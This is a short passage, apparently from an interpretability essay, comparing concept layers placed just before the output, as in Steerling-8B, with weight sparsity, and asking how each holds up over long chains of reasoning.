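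This arithmetic is too pessimistic because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes. The effect also depends on where the constraint is applied. In Steerling-8B and the models of Sun and colleagues, the concepts come after the trunk, just before the output, so later steps can still use everything the trunk computed at earlier ones. Weight sparsity affects every layer at every step. Long reasoning should therefore suffer less from a concept layer near the output than from weight sparsity. But such a layer explains only the choice of each word, not the computation in the trunk, where most of the reasoning takes place.
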